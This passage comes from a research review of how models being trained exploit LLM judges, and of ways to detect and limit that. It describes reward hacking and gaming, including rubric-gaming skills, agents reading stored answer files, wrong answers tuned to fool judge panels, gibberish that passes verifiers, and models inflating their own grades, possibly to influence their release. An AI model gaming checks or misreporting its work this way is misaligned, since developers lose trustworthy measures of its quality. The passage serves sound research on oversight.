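Wahi also optimised the prompt of a judge of software quality to make its scores match those of expert engineers. After tuning, the judge matched the engineers' scores exactly on 80% of a subset of 15 software directories, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes those 15, the judge matched the engineers on 12 of them and on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The optimiser had fitted the judge to its tuning examples, much as it had fitted the agent to its judge.

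The size of that drop is uncertain because people had scored only the 15 directories, and a model that Wahi had adjusted to agree with the engineers scored the other 39. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from that model's mistakes, but a developer who relied on the 80% figure would still have trusted the judge too much.

Some of Wahi's failures had little to do with the judge's ability. Agents scored 47 out of 47 on one set of contract problems by reading stored files that contained the expected answers. Without those files, they scored 68.1%. In another case, a data error marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, so the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions to make it agree with the false label. A more capable judge would have made the same mistake if it had trusted that label.

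Tricks can also get into prompts when the judge is stronger than the model it grades. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) started with 148 writing requests that GPT-4o didn't follow reliably, and used GPT-5 to compare GPT-4o's answers and rewrite the prompts. GPT-4.1 then checked the rewritten prompts for attempts to game the criteria. It flagged 37% of those from the paper's own method and 86% of those from TextGrad, an existing method that also used GPT-5.

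In one example, TextGrad changed a request for at least 50 sentences into a request for exactly 65. A 65-sentence answer meets the original request, so a grader would be right to pass it. The change satisfies a criterion in an unwanted way but doesn't fool the judge. The absolute figures also need caution, because GPT-4.1 flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts. Singhal and colleagues think their method produced fewer such tricks because it revises only the losing prompt in each comparison, which gives a trick fewer chances to build up.

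### Skills that gamed a rubric

Some agents store what they learn as skills, written instructions that they use on later tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, built a loop that wrote, tested and discarded skills without changing the model's weights. Claude Opus 4.7 played every role in the loop. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that was not part of the loop, compared the final results with those from before the loop began.

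In one task, the agent wrote sections of analysts' reports from supplied evidence. Part of the scoring rubric counted tags that linked statements to that evidence. The skills taught the agent to write the tag in place of the number it was supposed to support, and about 30% of tags had no number beside them. The skills also taught it to make up confident forecasts, which the rubric rewarded as good style. The rubric score rose by 0.26, but Opus 4.8 preferred the original reports in 88% of the comparisons it decided.

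Zhang and colleagues added a check for tags without numbers and ran the loop again. The share of these tags fell to about 1%, and the rubric score rose further. Yet Opus 4.8 still preferred the original reports almost as often as before. It explained that it objected to the tags themselves, although the task required them. The researchers then explained the required format to Opus 4.8 and had it judge the same pairs again. The table shows how often it preferred the reports written with the skills.

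| | Without an explanation of the format | With an explanation of the format |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new check | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the new check | 12.6% | 77.0% |

The 88% figure therefore greatly exaggerated the damage. With the format explained, reports from the gamed loop were about as good as the originals, so the skills had raised the rubric score without a matching gain in quality. After the new check was added, the skills improved the reports. The outside judge was stronger than the models in the loop and exposed the gaming, but at first it also misjudged most of the good reports because it lacked one fact about the task. The exploited flaw was in what the rubric counted, so the case provides little evidence about how capable a judge inside a loop must be.

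### When a judge decides which changes to keep

A judge that is generally stronger than the agent may still know too little about a subject to decide which skills to keep. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, with Claude Haiku as the agent and Claude Sonnet, usually the more capable model, as the main judge. The judge had no reference answers.

They assume that such a judge works out its own answer and accepts the agent's answer if the two match. Suppose the judge solves a share $c$ of questions that each have $k$ possible answers, and that its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones. It then accepts a correct answer with probability $t = c$ and a wrong one with probability $f = (1-c)/(k-1)$. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, AUC is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+t-f)$, which gives

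$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}.$$

The AUC is above 0.5 only if $c$ is greater than $1/k$, that is, only if the judge does better than guessing. If the judge and the agent tend to make the same mistakes, the AUC is lower than the formula predicts. The formula doesn't apply when the judge can use a simple check instead of solving the problem.

Sonnet solved 26.7% of research-level mathematics questions with five options, where guessing would solve 20%. The formula then gives an AUC of at most 0.542, and Chen and colleagues measured 0.489, which is no better than chance. On factual questions, Sonnet solved 56.7% and the AUC was 0.735. They calculated both measured AUCs by comparing only answers to the same question. Including comparisons between answers to different questions would have raised the AUC on factual questions to 0.855, because the judge also gave higher scores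 to answers to easier questions.

In a small pilot, judges controlled which changes to the skills the system kept. On mathematics, the judge's AUC was 0.425, which is worse than chance, and the final skills scored 0.238, compared with 0.350 when the system accepted changes at random. Decisions based on the true answers reached only 0.363, so even accurate judging could gain little over random decisions. On factual questions, a judge with an AUC of 0.735 accepted no harmful changes but rejected many useful ones, and the final score of 0.825 was no better than the 0.875 from random decisions. Each condition had only two or three runs, which is too few for precise comparisons.

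The mathematics results fit the judge account, because a judge's ability at the task matters more here than its general strength relative to the agent. But the loops were too short and too few to show whether the skills would eventually exploit the judge that worked on factual questions.

### Is training more dangerous than selection or prompting?

One might expect the method that can change a model most to be the most dangerous. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi examines this idea mathematically. Let $g(\pi)$ be the judge's average score for a policy $\pi$ minus the policy's average true quality, and let $D$ be the KL divergence of $\pi$ from its starting point $\pi_0$. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, then

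$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{D}{2}}.$$

A policy that stays close to its starting point can therefore gain only a limited amount from the judge's mistakes, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. When scores and true quality run from 0 to 1, $M$ can be as large as 2. For best-of-4 selection, $D$ is at most 0.64 nats, which gives a limit of 1.13, even though the gap $g$ can never exceed 1.

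Distance also doesn't show which of two methods is more dangerous, because a policy can move a long way without approaching any of the judge's mistakes. Wahi gives an example with three equally common outputs, all worthless, where the judge gives one a perfect score. One method can shift the policy by 0.280 nats, but only away from that output, while a second can shift it towards that output by just 0.013 nats. The second method can still produce the larger gap between score and quality (0.40 compared with 0.33).

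Wahi then compares all three methods in a model with five possible outputs. The table lists each output's starting share, its true quality, and the scores two flawed judges would give it.

| Output | Starting share | True quality | Score from judge A | Score from judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
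| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A overrates two rare outputs, while judge B overrates the most common one. Average true quality starts at 0.31. Under judge A, best-of-n raises it to 0.68 with eight samples, but quality falls towards 0.10 as n grows, because the samples then almost always include the rare output e. A stand-in for training, which can change each output's share freely, raises quality to 0.67 before it falls to 0.40. A stand-in for prompting, which can shift the shares only in one direction and by a limited amount, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate entirely on the worst outputs.

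Under judge B, that limit gives no protection. The prompting method lowers quality to 0.04 while raising the score to 0.87, and selection and training also make the policy worse from the start. Judge B's flaw rewards an output that the model already produces half the time, so even a method with little freedom can exploit it. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that, during training, policies first exploited the flaws their answers already triggered most often.

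These calculations use invented numbers and no language models. Real prompts don't shift a model's answers along a single fixed direction, and real training doesn't explore every possible policy. Training is in principle at least as dangerous as prompting if it can produce every policy that a prompt can. But a prompt optimiser can write a trick directly into the instructions, so it may find one that training would take much longer to discover.

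## Would a better judge, several judges or a judge that learns solve it?

Training, selection and revision can all reward a judge's mistakes, so a judge that makes fewer of them helps to some extent. Wang's policies exploited the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge the least, and Mahmoud and colleagues found much less undeserved credit with gpt-oss-120b as the judge than with GPT-4o-mini. But different judges may miss the same errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (not the Zhou of *Variation in Verification*) tested this by showing one model's wrong answers to larger judges, judges from other families and a panel of three.

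### Wrong answers that fool other judges

Zhou trained models by self-play, in which one model both writes and judges the answers. In each round, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote and scored four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions, and Zhou then used DPO to train it on the accepted and rejected answers. In this run, described earlier, acceptance rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

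Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the policy's reasoning and allowing only a short answer in a fixed format, so that there would be many wrong answers to exploit. When the policy could reason first, the gap between the share of answers the judge accepted and the share that were correct was much smaller. With reasoning suppressed, a larger model was not much safer. After training, a 14-billion-parameter version accepted 92% of its own answers, although only 39% were correct.

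In self-play the judge changes along with the policy, so a higher acceptance rate could mean only that the judge has become more lenient. To check, Zhou had the untrained model grade answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. Zhou also repeated the training with correctness as the reward instead of the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the judge-truth gap hardly moved, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO.

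The table shows how other judges graded the same model's answers. The last two columns give $t - f$, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | $t-f$ before | $t-f$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
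| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

A better judge helped, since the 14-billion-parameter model separated right from wrong answers best before and after training. But its $t - f$ still fell by more than half, even though the policy had never trained against it.

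The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did, yet after training it passed 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than the 57% passed by the Llama judge alone. The panel passed 44% before training, so self-play added 11 percentage points in the run shown in the table, which was the mildest of three. Across all three runs, the panel's average rate rose from 44% to 65%.

Using the panel as the reward did not help either. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy stayed the same. The 14-billion-parameter judge took no part in this training, but the share it accepted also rose, from 56% to 85%, so the policy had learned to make errors that a judge outside the panel also accepted.

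### Why judges miss the same errors

Suppose that half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and that each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. All three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, but they do so 36.5% of the time because they all respond to plausibility. If training makes nine in ten wrong answers plausible, the 36.5% rises to 66%.

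Zhou states this more generally. Let $q_i(z)$ be the probability that judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer of plausibility $z$. If every judge is more likely to accept more plausible answers, and their verdicts are otherwise independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i q_i(z)\Big] \ge \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[q_i(z)\big].$$

The left side is the panel's false-positive rate, and the right side is what it would be if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. Majority voting has a similar weakness. If some wrong answers are so plausible that every judge almost always accepts them, no voting rule will reject them.

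In the run shown in the table, all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, that number would have been about 497, so shared mistakes explain only part of the panel's failure. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would still have passed 47% of the wrong answers, because two of the judges accepted more than 90% of them.

The argument also assumes that every judge responds to the same signal, which is only partly true. Wang found that answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, and Zhou's Llama judge was less affected by self-play than the others. A panel should therefore work better if its members fail for different reasons. A panel also works better on errors that no policy has learned to exploit. When Zhou had three judges grade programs from an untrained model, the strictest judge accepted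 26% of the faulty programs, while 16% were accepted by all three. That reduction is useful, but 16% is still more than twice the rate expected if the judges' mistakes were unrelated.

### Making the judge answer first

A judge could stop relying on how plausible an answer looks if it had to solve the problem itself, but telling it to solve the problem was not enough. When Zhou instructed the 4-billion-parameter judge to work out the answer independently and reject if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

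The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and could accept only if the two matched. The judge could see the policy's answer throughout. This test had only 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one mistake, but results were similar on all 1,319 test questions, where a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. The method also worked for the Llama judge, whose $t - f$ rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

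Zhou's explanation is that a visible answer anchors the judge, so that its own working drifts towards what it has been shown. Committing to an answer first prevents this, and it also puts a ceiling on the false-positive rate. Suppose the policy's answer is wrong. The judge accepts it only if its own answer is the same, in which case the judge's answer is wrong too. The judge therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes:

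$$f \le 1 - c,$$

where $c$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy gets wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems, so the ceiling was about 0.07. The measured rate of 0.012 was lower still because two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem are often different numbers.

The ceiling also provides a test of whether a judge works independently. The judge that Zhou merely told to solve the problem had a rate of 0.719, about ten times the ceiling of 0.07, so it can't have been comparing the policy's answer with an independent one. Assuming the judge did try to solve the problem and compare answers, as instructed, Zhou calculates from the excess $\Delta = 0.719 - 0.07$ that its answer and the policy's shared at least $2\Delta^2 \approx 0.84$ nats of information, or 1.2 bits.

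Zhou had a judge solve the problems without seeing the policy's answers, then used its verdicts as the reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Zhou also trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Three of five runs ended in hacking when Gemma scored its own answers after seeing them, but none of three did when the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved the problems independently and supplied the reward. Accuracy stayed roughly flat in all these runs, so they show that judging by independent solving prevents hacking but not that a policy can learn much from it.

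The judge in these experiments was also strong. The same Qwen model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but about 20% as a policy, because Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning. In the Gemma runs, the independent judge could reason and write up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that scored visible answers was limited to 256. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the judge reason and write more, not only from making it commit to an answer.

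### When the judge can't solve the problem

The ceiling protects least when the judge is weaker than the policy. Let $s$ be the judge's accuracy over all questions and $p$ the policy's. The judge accepts a wrong answer only on a question that it gets wrong itself, so wrongly accepted answers make up at most $1-s$ of all answers. Wrong answers in total make up $1-p$. Dividing one by the other gives

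$$f \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-s}{1-p}\right).$$

If the judge solves 93% of the problems and the policy solves 20%, the ceiling on the false-positive rate is 0.09. If the policy improves to 90% and the judge stays the same, the ceiling rises to 0.70. Once the policy is as accurate as the judge, the ceiling is 1, so the two accuracies no longer limit the false-positive rate.

Kenton and colleagues' judge solved about 66% of the problems and their policy peaked near 73%, so this version of the bound would have given no protection. Wrong answers that earned reward could still have made up no more than 34% of all answers, the share reached in the earlier example of a policy that copies its judge. As in that example, the judge would also have rejected correct answers to the problems it got wrong.

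How close a judge comes to the ceiling depends on the type of question. When a question has only two possible answers, the false-positive rate equals the ceiling, as in the formula Chen and colleagues used. When answers are numerical and open-ended, matching errors are less common at first, but training rewards the policy for producing them.

Zhou tested weaker judges on programming, using best-of-n selection instead of training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a judge selected from them, and hidden tests showed whether the selected programs worked. When the same model was the judge, the gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 percentage points with one program to 59 with 16. The pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

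Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap at 16 programs from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. Zhou concludes that the method requires a judge that can solve the task. The gaps were also fairly small for 4- and 14-billion-parameter judges using the method (0.31 and 0.23), but Zhou gives no figures for those judges without it, so the direct evidence for this requirement comes from two judges.

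A weaker judge can do better if it has a way to check an answer without solving the problem. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on integration problems. On the qualifying test of the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition, GPT-4o scored 42%. The reasoning model scored 50% before training and 67% after, and was still improving when the researchers stopped to save money. The test has only 20 problems, so the scores are rough. But the result fits the earlier point about verification, because checking an integral by differentiating it is usually much easier than finding it.

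Simonds and colleagues also found that a judge may not use an easy check unless the prompt spells it out. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was a frozen copy of the same model that saw the policy's answer but not its reasoning. The policy learned to exploit the judge under three of the four prompts the researchers tried. Under the most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked the answers. GPT-4o, used as the judge, was much less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

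### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Fine-tuning a judge can make it more accurate on a fixed test but worse to train against. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found this with verifiers that are given the correct answer and only have to decide whether the policy's answer matches it. Rule-based programs can do this, but they rejected about 14% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers, mostly because of unfamiliar formats. They also rejected more correct answers when stronger models wrote them. Huang and colleagues therefore had a 1.5-billion-parameter language model recheck the answers that a program rejected.

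They then fine-tuned this model for the task. On answers the program had rejected, its true-positive rate rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 0.68 to 0.73. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each version, the original worked better, despite being less accurate.

| What graded the answers | Policy's best average score on mathematics benchmarks | Reward hacking detected |
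|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 55.0 | No |
| Program and original model | 57.3 | No |
| Program and fine-tuned model | 55.6 | Yes |

The reward jumped after about 450 iterations with the fine-tuned model, but GPT-4o's comparisons of sampled policy answers with the correct ones showed no matching improvement. True accuracy eventually collapsed, as the policy had learned to submit stray symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. Hacking also appeared when Huang and colleagues trained on a second set of mathematics problems and on general science questions.

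The original model could also be fooled. When the researchers showed it worthless answers directly, it accepted 24% of those made of stray symbols and 21% of the gibberish. The fine-tuned version accepted 30% and 11%, so it was better at rejecting gibberish, one of the two kinds of answer that the policy used against it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to find the original model's flaws. Another possibility, based on the exposure account of Lyu and colleagues, is that the policy rarely wrote such answers during that run. Under either explanation, a judge that was not exploited in one training run could be exploited in the next.

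A judge can be both accurate and robust, however. A 3-billion-parameter verifier that gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning was more accurate than the fine-tuned model and accepted about 1% or less of each main type of worthless answer. During training, the rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues think an answer can more easily influence the verdict when the verifier writes out its reasoning. This doesn't contradict the advice to make a judge solve the problem first, because these verifiers already had the correct answer.

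Larger verifiers generally accepted fewer of the worthless answers, but specialised training could undo this advantage. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% on average, while a version of the same size specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0%.

### Updating the judge with outside labels

Huang and colleagues tested only judges that were frozen during training. Updating the judge as the policy changes could correct its errors before the policy exploits them widely, but only if the update supplies new information about which answers are wrong. That information can come from known answers, human labels or programs that test the answers.

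Updating the judge in this way helps even when no policy is being trained against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned judges on answers from older models and tested them on answers from newer ones. The older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. In each test, the researchers gave the judge one correct and one wrong answer from the same model and asked which was better.

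The researchers trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, in three different ways. All nine versions were less accurate on the newer models' answers than on the older models', by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this loss comes from the mismatch between the answers a judge learned from and those it grades. Retraining on the newer answers improved accuracy on them in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did slightly worse on older ones, which should have been easier. Some of the loss may also arise because stronger models make subtler errors, as Zhou and colleagues found in *Variation in Verification*.

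A developer may not need to train a new judge from scratch for each new model. Singh and colleagues took the three judges they had trained with DPO on older answers and trained them further on newer ones. On the newer answers, two became about as accurate as judges trained from scratch, and the third was 3.3 points behind.

These judges learned from pairs in which an answer key identified the correct member. A developer who relies on a reference-free judge usually lacks such a key. In 17 of 18 comparisons on the mathematics problems, judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training, by as much as 10 points. A small set of new labels may therefore not be enough, and a judge can also overfit to it, as Wahi's judge of software quality did.

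None of the newer models had trained against these judges, so the losses come from the judges becoming outdated, not from hacking. A policy in training would also keep changing after each update. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer interfaces, describes WebRL, a system that retrains its reward model on the current policy's attempts for this reason. The survey still lists keeping a judge robust under long optimisation as an open problem.

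### Updating the judge with its own verdicts

Labels are expensive, so some developers have tried to improve the judge without new ones. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that a frozen reward model limits how far a policy can improve, and proposed using the policy as its own judge so that the judge also improves during training. They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on human-written answers and examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five, and the researchers used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer over its lowest. The updated model wrote and graded the next batch of answers.

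The model became a better judge by one measure. Its agreement with people about which of two answers was better rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although it received no further human labels. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its judging improved because it was getting better at following instructions in general.

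But the researchers measured agreement on answers that people had written, which doesn't show whether the model could spot the flaws in its own latest answers. Those answers had become 2.3 times as long on average, and language-model judges often favour longer answers. In a small human evaluation, the researchers rated answers themselves and also found improvement. They ran only three rounds and left open whether reward hacking could occur in their framework.

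*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addressed the judging more directly, out of concern that a policy would overfit to a judge that did not improve. A single 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote answers, graded each of them 11 times, and then, as a "meta-judge", compared pairs of its own gradings to decide which was more accurate. The researchers used DPO to train the model on both the preferred answers and the preferred gradings. To stop answers from growing longer, they preferred the shortest answer among those with nearly the top score.

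After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding training with the same length control reached 35.5%. The extra role seems to have helped, but it is unclear why, because the researchers trained the judging role only in the first two rounds, and the largest difference between the two methods, about four points, appeared in the fourth.

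A meta-judge can correct careless grading, because comparing two gradings gives the model another chance to notice a mistake. It can't be relied on to correct a mistake that the model makes in every role. If the model finds a faulty argument convincing, it will tend to accept the argument as a judge and prefer the grading that accepted it as a meta-judge, and training will make such gradings more common. In a mild example from the study, the meta-judge preferred longer gradings, much as the judge preferred longer answers, and the researchers had to filter out the longest gradings. A shared error of reasoning would be harder to filter out because, unlike length, it isn't easy to measure.

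In Zhou's self-play experiments, the judge had the policy's latest weights in every round but no outside information about which answers were correct. The gap between its verdicts and the truth stayed the same or grew. Freezing the judge would not have solved the problem, because the untrained judge also accepted far more of the later wrong answers than of the earlier ones.

A frozen judge may limit how much a model improves, even without reward hacking. Simonds and colleagues had a Qwen2.5-7B model write its own integration problems and solve them, while a frozen copy of the model judged the solutions. The model's score on the Integration Bee test rose by 8 points to 43% and then levelled off. They think the frozen judge was probably the limit and suggest updating both models in future work. But they say it is unknown whether models get better at exploiting judges faster than judges get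 better at detecting the exploitation.

### Rewarding a model with its own grade

The drift is most direct when a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, because it can then get more reward by raising the grade without improving the answer. Africa and Ting (2025) tested this case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each wrote an answer and then graded it, and reinforcement learning trained both the answering and the grading. In self-rewarding training, by contrast, the model is trained to write answers that score well but not to give high scores.

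A model rewarded according to its own grades can gain by inflating them. If the highest possible grade is 1 and honest grades for its work average at most $r$, always giving the top grade raises its average reward by at least $1-r$. The worse the model is at the task, the larger the gain. Once every answer gets the top grade, better answers no longer increase the reward.

Africa and Ting compared three conditions over 500 rounds of training. In one, the model graded itself and that grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an external measure of quality. In the control condition, the model received the external reward and did not grade itself. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news articles in one sentence.

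The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the quality of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grades exceeded measured quality by 0.92, but that figure exaggerates the effect of the reward. The quality measure counts words shared with a reference summary, so it can give a good summary a low score. The models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when their grades did not affect the reward, so making the grade the reward added about 0.37. For film reviews, the inflation was only about 0.20.

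Inflating grades did not always prevent learning. Mistral reached 75% accuracy on arithmetic while overrating its answers, whereas Llama mostly stopped trying to do the task. Africa and Ting tested only these two fairly small models. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the grades don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developer releases it.

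## How can it be detected and limited without an answer for every task?

A developer who can't check every answer can usually check a few hundred, which is enough to notice severe judge hacking. This holds whether training relies on a critic, a panel, a judge that commits to its own answer before grading, or a rule that blocks known tricks in prompts. Small losses are much harder to see. A developer can also limit how far training moves the policy, or steer it away from answers whose high scores look fragile.

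### A small set of hidden labels

The developer sets aside some tasks and obtains trusted labels for them, such as known answers, experts' grades or the results of program tests. At regular points in training, the policy answers these tasks and the judge grades the answers as usual, but the results are never used in the reward. Lyu and colleagues did this every 10 steps with 100 problems, each answered twice, and a program compared the final answers with the correct ones. They also checked the program against a blind hand audit of 200 answers. The two agreed on 195, and the other five were correct but lacked the required format.

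The developer then plots the judge's acceptance rate, the true accuracy and the two error rates over time. The developer needs more than one curve because different problems can look alike on a single curve.

| Judge's acceptance rate | True accuracy | Judge's errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Roughly steady | The policy is improving |
| Rises | Flat or falling | More wrong answers accepted | Judge hacking |
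| Flat or falling | Rises | More correct answers rejected | The judge is penalising real improvement |
| Rises on training tasks only | Flat | Roughly steady on hidden tasks | The policy is memorising what the judge accepts |

Testing the judge before training can't replace this monitoring, because policies in Lyu and colleagues' experiments learned to exploit judges with balanced accuracies of 0.93 and above. An exposure audit can suggest which flaw to watch for, but only among those the developer already knows about.

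A judge that accepts answers at random can still agree with the truth at a high rate. Suppose a policy gets 95% of its answers right, and the judge accepts a random 95% of all the answers. The judge agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$), and its acceptance rate equals the policy's true accuracy, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct.

### What 200 labels can reveal

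If the policy gets about 60% of the hidden tasks right, the standard error of its measured accuracy with 200 labels is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval therefore extends about 7 points either way. When a developer compares two checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) on separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points, so a change of less than about 10 points could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, it would have to be about 14 points.

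Using the same tasks at each checkpoint removes the luck of drawing easier or harder ones. If the policy's answers switch between right and wrong, in either direction, on 20% of the tasks, the standard error of the difference is at most 3.2 points, and a change of about 6 points can be distinguished from chance. Halving that error takes four times as many labels. With separate task sets, detecting a change of 2 points would take roughly 4,600 labels at each checkpoint.

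Hacking is often easier to see in the judge's errors than in the policy's accuracy. Suppose accuracy stays at 60% while the judge's false-positive rate rises from 0.30 to 0.80, as in the earlier example. On 200 tasks, the judge would then accept about 64 of the 80 wrong answers, up from about 24, which is a far larger increase than chance would explain. A rise from 0.30 to 0.40 would add only 8 accepted answers and could go unnoticed. The false-positive rate also becomes harder to measure as the policy improves, because a policy with 90% accuracy gives only 20 wrong answers on 200 tasks.

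A specific trick is even easier to detect if almost no answers contain it at first. If 5% of answers contain it, the standard error with 200 independent answers is only 1.5 percentage points. This helps explain how Lyu and colleagues could use a threshold of five points, although their answers came in pairs and were not fully independent.

Repeated testing causes false alarms. With 30 checkpoints and a 5% false-alarm rate per test, a developer would expect one or two alarms even if nothing changed. The checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy is also usually less accurate than it appears. If 30 checkpoints were equally good and their measurement errors independent, the top scorer would appear about 7 points better than it is. The developer therefore needs a separate set of labels for the final evaluation. A developer who keeps changing the training recipe until the hidden results look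 good needs one too, because the hidden labels have then influenced training indirectly.

### Using the judge to save labels

Since trusted labels are expensive, a developer might have the judge grade thousands of answers and use a few labels to correct its mistakes. One way to do this is called prediction-powered inference. Write $v$ for the judge's verdict on an answer and $s$ for the truth, each 1 or 0. With $N$ answers that only the judge has graded and $n$ that also have labels, the estimated accuracy is

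$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - v_i).$$

Suppose the judge accepts 89% of 10,000 answers. If its acceptance rate on the labelled answers is 29 points above their true accuracy, the estimated accuracy for the full set is 60%. The correction works even after the policy has learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, provided the developer labels the policy's current answers.

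*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes including the judge's true- and false-positive rates in the estimate and letting them differ between kinds of output. That could help with a frozen judge, since training changes which kinds of wrong answer are common. But a policy may also produce a new kind of answer for which nobody has measured the rates.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels a judge can save. They allow the developer to combine verdicts and labels in any way that gives the right accuracy on average, and they show that this can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

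$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the MCC that Kenton and colleagues tracked during training.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels, however many answers it grades. The theorem assumes that the truth and the judge's verdicts are yes or no, and that the developer chooses the labelled answers at random. It also treats agreement and accuracy as comparable measures of ability, which makes sense only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

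A judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth exactly as often as the model is right, so the theorem covers judges that agree with the truth no more often than this one. The most informative of these never accepts a wrong answer but rejects enough correct ones to make as many mistakes as the model does. For a model with accuracy $p$, this judge's squared correlation with the truth is $1 - 1/(2p)$, which limits the saving in labels to a factor of $2p$. At 60% accuracy, 200 labels are then worth at most 240. The factor approaches two only as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

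Even a fairly good judge may save few labels once a policy has exploited it, which is when the developer needs labels most. A judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones agrees with the truth 85% of the time on a policy with 60% accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover this judge, because its 85% agreement exceeds the policy's 60% accuracy, but the formula gives a factor of only 1.9. When the judge accepts 80% of wrong answers, the factor falls to 1.06, so 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are about as informative as 212 labels alone.

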